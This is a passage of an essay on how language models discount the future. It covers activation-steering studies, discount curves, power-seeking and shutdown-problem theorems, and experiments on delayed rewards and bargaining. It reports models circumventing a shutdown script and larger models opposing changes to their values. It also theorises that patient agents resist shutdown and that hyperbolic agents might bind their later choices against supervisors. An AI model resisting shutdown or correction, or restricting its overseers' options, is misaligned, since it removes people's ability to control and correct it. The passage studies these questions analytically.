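For comparison, someone who discounts at 5% a year would choose the later payment in 76% of these prompts. Qwen3-32B was therefore much less patient than the models in *EconEvals* before steering, and about as patient after it was steered towards the long term.

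The two directions differed most at a delay of ten years. The model would wait for about 1.8 times as much money, a return of roughly 6% a year, when pushed towards the long term, but refused even 100 times as much when pushed towards the short term. Random vectors had smaller effects and didn't consistently shift its choices either way.

These shifts required a very large intervention. In the planning test, the strongest vector was between 36% and 63% as long as the activations. To look for side effects, Mráz and Shenk gave the steered model 180 tasks from TravelPlanner, a test that requires a complete itinerary. Moderate steering towards the long term slightly raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed. Steering towards the short term lowered it, as did the strongest steering towards the long term. Almost no plan met all the requirements even without steering, so the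 gain doesn't show that the model had become a good planner.

#### Shape or steepness?

Steering clearly changed how steeply the model discounts. Mráz and Shenk fitted no discount function, so they don't show whether it also changed the shape of the curve. Steering had most of its effect at long delays, but a change in steepness alone would produce that pattern. For example, if a hyperbolic discounter's rate k rises from 0.1 to 1 per year, the delayed payment she would want instead of $1,000 today increases by about $2.50 for a one-day wait and by $9,000 for a ten-year wait.

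The published averages allow a rough check of whether steering changed the type of discount curve. When steered towards the short term, the model refused every offer only at ten years, so its indifference multiple at five years must have been below 100. An exponential curve below 100 at five years can average at most about 3.5 over the 12 delays, but the measured average was 8.34. The unsteered model stayed below 100 even at ten years, which limits an exponential curve to an average of about 2.3, compared with the measured 2.67. Neither curve looks exponential, so there is no sign that steering turned a hyperbolic curve into an exponential one or the reverse. A proper test would fit both types of curve to all 768 answers in each condition.

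### "Myopic reward" tests and fine-tuning

Researchers were steering models towards impatience before anyone fitted discount curves to the results. In 2022, Perez and colleagues introduced multiple-choice questions that included a test called "myopic reward", in which one answer takes a smaller reward sooner and the other takes a larger one later. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used the myopic reward questions to build and test a steering vector. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) builds vectors from 950 of these questions and tests them on another 50.

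Llama 2 13B Chat gave the impatient answer an average probability of 0.49, so it had almost no overall preference. Adding the vector raised this to 0.66, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.44. An instruction to favour immediate rewards raised the probability to 0.81, and the instruction and vector together raised it to 0.94. Mráz and Shenk didn't compare their vector with an instruction, so a sentence in the prompt might have shifted the money answers in their study just as far.

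Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat on either the impatient or the patient answers. GPT-4 then rated how impatient the model's open-ended replies were, on a scale up to 10.

| Training | No steering | With the impatience vector added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| On impatient answers | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| On patient answers | 0.92 | 6.00 |

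Training on patient answers made the model's replies less impatient. But when the researchers added the vector, the trained model became more impatient than the original did with the same vector. The training had changed the model's default replies without removing whatever the vector acts on. A model fine-tuned to be patient may therefore still be capable of impatience, although the experiment covers one old model and doesn't measure a discount rate.

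Vectors built from the base version of Llama 2, before its post-training, also steered the chat version, especially in layers 10 to 15. At least part of what they act on must therefore come from learning to predict text, whatever effect post-training has on the discount rate.

### What a working vector establishes

The money test is good evidence that Qwen3-32B has a representation that affects choices about delay, because the vector came from a different kind of question. It is weaker evidence that this representation is specifically of time preference. In the training questions, long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more urgent. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their vector may represent this whole style of answer, with patience as one part of it.

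A vector can also work without being the one the model itself uses. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun also notes that steering often has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some questions, which an average can hide.

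Steering also doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal. The researchers add the vector at every step, and the answers shift only while they do. A lasting goal would have to influence the model's choices from one task to the next without the vector, and these experiments mostly use single questions. The experiments also require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for Claude, GPT or Gemini. It is unknown whether the low discount rates of those models depend on a similar representation.

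## What does a model's weight on the future mean for how it acts?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues infer from the shape of discount curves that larger models place considerable weight on future value, because a hyperbolic curve "places greater weight on long-term outcomes". This is true compared with an exponential curve fitted to the same near-term choices, but false as a claim about how much a model values the future overall.

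### From the shape of a curve to weight on the future

If someone needs at least $1,300 in a year to give up $1,000 now, a hyperbolic curve and an exponential curve can both fit that choice. But a reward 50 years away keeps about 6% of its value on the hyperbolic curve and only about two millionths on the exponential one. The longest delay in *Utility Engineering* was five years, so any difference between the curves beyond that is an extrapolation.

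The inference fails when two choosers discount at different rates. With a hyperbolic k of 100% a year, a reward one year away keeps 50% of its value, compared with 95% for an exponential chooser at 5% a year. The hyperbolic chooser values a reward more than the exponential chooser does only if it is more than about 90 years away, the point where 1 + t = exp(0.05t). The table gives this crossing point for other values of k, with the exponential rate held at 5%.

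| Hyperbolic k, per year | Value kept after one year | Years until the curves cross | Value kept at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 25 | 28% |
| 30% | 77% | 58 | 5% |
| 100% | 50% | 90 | 1% |
| 475% (Kirby's control group) | 17% | 128 | 0.2% |

The hyperbola is higher at every delay only if k is no greater than the exponential rate.

If payments never end, the hyperbolic chooser does put more total weight on the future than the exponential chooser, but only because of payments in the extremely distant future. Suppose both expect $1 a year forever. The exponential chooser, at 5%, values the whole stream at 1/0.05, or $20. The hyperbolic chooser, with a k of 100%, values the first T years at ln(1 + T) dollars. That value has no upper limit, but it takes about 485 million years of payments to reach $20.

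People also discount hyperbolically, and economists use this to explain why people fail to save. A hyperbola was the standard description of choices like those of the heroin patients in Kirby's study, and nobody concluded that the patients gave much weight to the future. The low interest rates in *EconEvals* are better evidence that recent models value future money highly, and those rates barely fall with delay after the first month.

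### What a hyperbolic agent would do

The shape of the curve does matter for an agent, meaning a model that takes many actions to complete a task. An agent that discounts hyperbolically from the present moment can make plans and then drop them, like the chooser who planned to wait for $120 but took the $100. An agent working on a month-long software project might schedule thorough testing for the last week, then skip the tests when that week arrives because the reward for declaring the project finished is now immediate.

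A hyperbolic agent that could foresee its preferences reversing would have a motive to restrict its later choices. With a k of 0.25 a month, a person values $120 in thirteen months at $28.20 today and $100 in twelve months at $25. She would therefore pay up to about $3.20 now to have someone withdraw the $100 offer. An AI agent might do something similar by starting a process that it can't stop, or by leaving instructions for its later runs. This could make it harder to supervise, because removing an option from itself may also remove it from the people in charge. An exponential agent has no reason to restrict its later choices in this way.

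A hyperbolic agent that does not foresee its reversals could be exploited by the trader from the first section, who collected $6 in fees on a promise of $100. If such an agent managed thousands of contracts for a company, it could lose money on each one. No published experiment seems to have offered a language model this sequence of trades, and GPT-4o's unremarkable score on the reversal test leaves it unclear whether even a model with a clearly hyperbolic curve would accept them.

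### Patience and power

Researchers connect discounting with safety because of an agent's patience, whatever the shape of its discount curve. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies the connection in Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The environment has a finite number of states, and at each step the agent takes an action that leads to a new state with some reward. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With a γ of 0 it considers only the next step, and with a γ near 1 it gives distant rewards nearly full weight.

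Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the highest total discounted reward available from s. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in s and rescales the result. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, so the state's power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there gets the better of two random rewards, so the state's power is 2/3.

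Some of the paper's results hold for every discount factor γ. If the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, the first action tends to be optimal. This means that, across all the ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards among states, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second. These results require exact symmetries that few environments have.

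The results about shutdown apply to many more environments, but they assume a γ of 1, where the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. Shutdown leads to one state that the agent can never leave, while staying on usually gives it access to many states where it could settle. For most reward functions, the best state to settle in is not the shutdown state, so the optimal agent avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid an immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

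An agent's patience can determine whether it accepts shutdown. Suppose it can shut down now and get a reward of 0.5 at every later step, or walk for ten extra steps without reward and then get 0.9 at every step. Walking is better only if 0.9 × γ^10 is more than 0.5, which requires a discount factor γ above 0.943. A less patient agent accepts shutdown because it discounts the later, larger rewards too heavily.

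*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* only conjectures that patient agents, those with a γ near 1, tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that more impatient agents might still tend to gather power, but of a kind that brings reward quickly.

The theorems also describe perfectly optimal agents in finite environments where they can see the whole state, which no language model is. The theorems give every reshuffled reward function equal weight, although developers choose rewards with some care. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar objection to a related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Their theorem starts with a reward function that favours shutdown and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If γ is high enough,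 the agent then prefers to stay on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce either version, so when there are many such states, aversion to shutdown becomes very likely.

Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible because it means that an agent learns nothing about new situations from similar ones. He writes that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good objection to claims about how probable shutdown avoidance is, but it doesn't change the role of γ, because among agents that prefer to keep running, the more patient ones (those with a higher γ) still lose more by being shut down.

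### Paying to avoid shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that has a shutdown button and three possible actions. It can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h.

His First Theorem states that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. For an agent that maximises expected value, the reason is simple. If staying on is worth U and shutting down is worth P, preventing beats leaving by (g − f)(U − P), which is positive whenever U is greater than P. Thornley proves the result for a wider class of agents. As Thorstad lists them, the conditions are that:

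- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z;
- it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome;
- it doesn't mind when probability moves between outcomes it likes equally;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices;
- it cares about the results of tampering with the button and not about the tampering itself.

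The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether someone presses the button. According to the Third Theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether someone presses it later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more.

For example, suppose that someone may press the button in ten steps, that the agent can cut the probability from 50% to 10%, and that staying on is worth 100 units more to it than shutting down. The reduction is worth 40 units at the time, and γ^10 × 40 now. With a γ of 0.99, the agent would give up as many as 36 units to prevent the pressing. With 0.9 it would give up 14, and with 0.5 only 0.04. (This holds the 100 units fixed. In practice, a patient agent would probably also value a long future more.)

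A developer could therefore make an agent safer by making it impatient, but the agent would be less useful for long jobs. Suppose a job takes 500 steps and brings a reward only at the end. An agent with a γ of 0.9 gives that reward a weight of about 10^−23 and would abandon the job for almost any immediate reward. The agent needs a γ of 0.9986 to give the final reward half its full weight. With that γ, it would give up 39 of the 40 units to protect itself from the button, so an agent patient enough to do the job has hardly any of the safety that impatience offers.

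Because of the shape of its discount curve, a hyperbolic agent might keep planning to resist shutdown without ever doing so, unless it had found a way to bind itself earlier. Suppose protecting itself means giving up 20 units to gain 40 units ten steps later, and the agent has a hyperbolic k of 0.25 per step. Twenty steps before it must give up the 20 units, the agent values them at 3.3 and the later 40 at 4.7, so it plans to protect itself. When the time comes, it values the 40 units at only 11.4, so it keeps its 20 units and leaves the shutdown button alone.

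#### Patience without a wish to keep running

An agent could also be patient about its task and indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button that lengthens the game. According to Thorstad, the reward encourages an agent to collect as many coins as it can in the time it has, and to make short and long games equally likely. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

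Thorstad objects that an agent indifferent to the game's length gives up too much. If a longer game would yield 100 coins and a short one yields 1, an ordinary agent lengthens the game and gets 100, while the indifferent agent does so only half the time and averages about 50. The loss grows without limit as the longer game's payoff increases. He is right about the arithmetic, but many real assistants would lose much less because someone else sets the length of their tasks.

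He also questions whether the First Theorem applies when a person explicitly asks the agent to stop. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be harmful. An agent that cares about harm should then value staying on less, and one that cares about people's wishes will dislike defying them, which breaks the sixth condition. Thornley expects it to be hard to train an agent to have this aversion.

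The disagreement is about what the agent prefers, which its patience doesn't determine. Thornley's results apply in both directions, so a patient agent that wanted people to be able to stop it would also give up more to ensure they could. High patience makes an agent willing to sacrifice more for what it prefers, which is dangerous only if its preferences are bad.

A model can also resist shutdown without giving weight to the distant future. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. GPT-5, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. They had only a few problems left, so a model that gave no weight to anything beyond the current task could have done the same. An instruction to comply cut the figure to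 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down.

*Utility Engineering* provides a rough check on the link between discounting and power. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, then compared the scores with each model's utilities. Models with higher MMLU scores, whose discount curves were closer to hyperbolas, did not value non-coercive power more than other models did, and they valued coercive power less. The higher-scoring models were more opposed to having their values changed. The researchers found this concerning, but they say it does not show that current models actively resist correction. These results also come from forced choices, so they can't show what the models would do with real power.

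### Discount rates, γ and the length of tasks

The discount rate measured by money questions differs from the γ in these theorems. γ applies to each step of a task, and a step may last a second. Developers choose γ when they train a model by reinforcement learning, and it determines how much a reward at the end counts toward an early action. A model answers a question about $1,000 in five years with a single reply, and any reward in training comes soon afterward, because the five years exist only in the prompt. A model trained with a γ of 1 could therefore still learn to take the immediate money.

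Patience in Thornley's framework is a third quantity. The framework describes an agent's preferences after training and includes no training reward. Developers can choose the γ in a training algorithm, but they would have to test the finished agent to find out how patient it is.

People also describe models by the length of task they can complete, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. This is an ability, like applying a deadline correctly in the investment test, and it may vary independently of a model's willingness to wait for a larger reward. For example, a model may finish a week's work correctly and still choose $100 today over $120 tomorrow.

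### Agents that wait and bargain

A few experiments have measured what models do when waiting is part of a longer task. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for a better reward. In each simulated minute, an agent chose between eating the marshmallow for 1 point and waiting. Agents that waited all 20 minutes got 2 points. All 19,200 runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

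The agents waited to the end in 75.9% of runs. In 12.5% they ate at the first decision, which accounts for about half of all the marshmallows eaten. Any discount curve, exponential or hyperbolic, can explain eating at the start, so these runs don't establish present bias, though they may look like it. Neither kind of curve explains the nearly 12% of runs in which the agents ate later. The 2 points get closer every minute while the 1 point stays equally close, so an agent that waits at the start should find waiting easier from then on.

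An agent's persona affected its choice much more than the delay did. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult, and 33 times as high for agents told to crave sweets as for those told to feel neutral about them. Almost every agent given neither an age nor an attitude to sweets waited to the end. The model seems to have acted out how such characters behave, much as the DeepSeek model did when it simulated a typical person's choice on the price list.

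Agents that could see the choices of others in their group finished slightly less often than isolated ones (75.4% compared with 76.3%). Developers often try to improve agents' decisions by making them question themselves before acting, but in this experiment a compulsory question each minute lowered completion from 77.6% to 74.1%. Manakina and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one model, one pair of rewards and two possible actions. They also didn't ask the model about money, so the study can't show whether its stated discount rate would have predicted its waiting.

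#### What impatience costs in a negotiation

Bargaining gives patience a measurable price. In the model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, a seller and a buyer take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal to both. If the item costs the seller c and is worth v to the buyer, and the seller moves first, the theory predicts this price:

p = c + (v − c) × (1 − δb)/(1 − δs × δb)

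Here δs and δb are the fractions of value that the seller and buyer keep after each round of delay. If both are 0.8, the buyer gets 44% of the gain from trade. If the buyer's fraction is 0.9 instead, she gets 64%, because she loses less by rejecting a bad offer. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations found that more patient buyers paid lower prices.

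*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) used this formula in reverse to estimate patience from prices. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model now long out of date, negotiated over an item that cost the seller $1,000, and each knew the other's limit. If the two are equally patient, the seller's share of the gain should be 1/(1 + δ). When the prompts described the agents as patient, the seller got about 63%, which implies a δ of 0.59 per round. When the prompts described busy agents who wanted a quick deal, the seller got 78% and the implied δ fell to 0.28.

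These numbers are hard to interpret as patience. They measure discounting per round of messages, so they can't be compared with a yearly rate. The method also attributes the seller's whole advantage to discounting, although a high opening offer could have raised the price by itself. Its clearest result is that one sentence in the prompt can roughly halve the estimate.

A later paper, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), changed the incentive directly. In its main experiment, the prompt gave agents a formula that shrank their payoff with each round. Removing the formula from both the prompt and the payoffs made the negotiations longer but didn't change the main patterns in the outcomes. This matters in practice because, as the paper notes, commercial negotiation systems such as Pactum and Arkestro give their agents terms and limits but no discount factor. Any urgency these agents show has to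 come from elsewhere in the prompt or from training.

### Whose discount rate should an assistant use?

When an assistant chooses for a user, its own discount rate should not matter. Suppose a user can have $1,000 now or $1,100 in a year, and owes $1,000 on a credit card at 20% annual interest. She should take the $1,000 now, because her debt would otherwise grow to $1,200. A user with no debts and a savings account paying 4% should wait for the $1,100. An assistant that applies a 5% discount rate to everyone would tell both users to wait, which is the wrong advice for the first.

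Fish and colleagues found that models can apply an interest rate accurately if the prompt says the user wants it, but users rarely state one. An assistant could ask about debts, savings and how soon the user needs the money, or at least say which rate it has assumed. It should also consider where the user lives, since high inflation can make a later payment worth less than a smaller, earlier one. The chooser's country did not affect the choices of the models tested on the price list.

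The choice of discount rate matters more as the delay grows. At 5% a year, compounded annually, $10,000 in thirty years is worth about $2,300 today, and at 2% it is worth about $5,500. An assistant advising on a pension can therefore change its answer completely by changing a discount rate the user never sees. Market rates can't fully determine which rate to use, because how much someone wants to spend at 40 and at 80 depends on her health, her family and what she enjoys. A default rate in a widely used model would also push millions of people in the same direction.

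"The user's own rate" is ambiguous if she discounts hyperbolically. In January she may tell an assistant to move $200 a month into savings and not to let her stop. In June she tells it to release the money. If the assistant follows the January instruction, it treats her later wish as temptation, but if it follows the June one, she can't rely on it to hold her to a plan. Callender's example of the rent suggests that her circumstances may instead have changed, and that both instructions were reasonable when she gave them. The assistant can't use her discount curve to tell whether she is giving in to temptation or responding to a change. It would do better to remind her of the plan, ask what has changed, and then do as she says, unless she agreed in advance to a stricter rule such as a week's delay on withdrawals.

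### Do money questions say anything about goals?

There is a good case that a model's choices between money now and money later are very weak evidence of how much it cares about the future, because a sensible choice depends on interest rates, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. Imagine an agent whose only goal is to have as many trees as possible standing in 2100, and which can invest money at 5%. It should take $100 now over $104 in a year, because the $100 will grow to $105 by then and buy more trees. This choice looks mildly impatient, but the agent doesn't discount trees at all, and an agent that cared only about next year could make the same choice.

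In experiments on conduct, a persona or a sentence about being busy changed how models waited and bargained. Most studies of discounting used hypothetical money.

The main reason to take models' stated preferences seriously is that they predict some of the models' other choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility in earlier forced choices. The largest models chose that option more than 60% of the time. The researchers also found that larger models value some situations as means to an end. In 20 invented scenarios, the larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting situations matched the chances that these would lead to good outcomes. The match disappeared when the researchers made the chances unrealistic. Together with Mráz and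 Shenk's steering experiment, in which a vector built from planning questions changed choices about money, these results make it unlikely that the stated preferences are meaningless.

But neither result in *Utility Engineering* involved delays, and naming a painting is still a statement rather than an action. Fish and colleagues checked whether one of their other tests generalised, and found that models favouring equal pay over efficiency also leaned more towards the Democratic Party in two separate evaluations. They don't report a similar check for patience. For now, a model's discount rate on money is reasonable evidence of the financial advice it will give, but weak evidence of what it would pursue over a long task.

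An experiment could test whether models with low discount rates on money are also more willing to delay work to build a useful tool. Suppose an agent has 100 steps and can either process one document per step or spend the first 20 steps building a tool that doubles its speed. With the tool, it processes 160 documents instead of 100, but an agent that discounts each step should build it only if its γ is above about 0.968. By varying how long the tool takes to build, a researcher could estimate each model's γ from its choices and compare it with the model's discount rate on money. The researcher would first have to check that each model can work out which plan processes more documents. Fish and colleagues found that some models explore too little in business simulations lasting 100 periods, and an agent that doesn't see the benefit of an early investment behaves like an impatient one.
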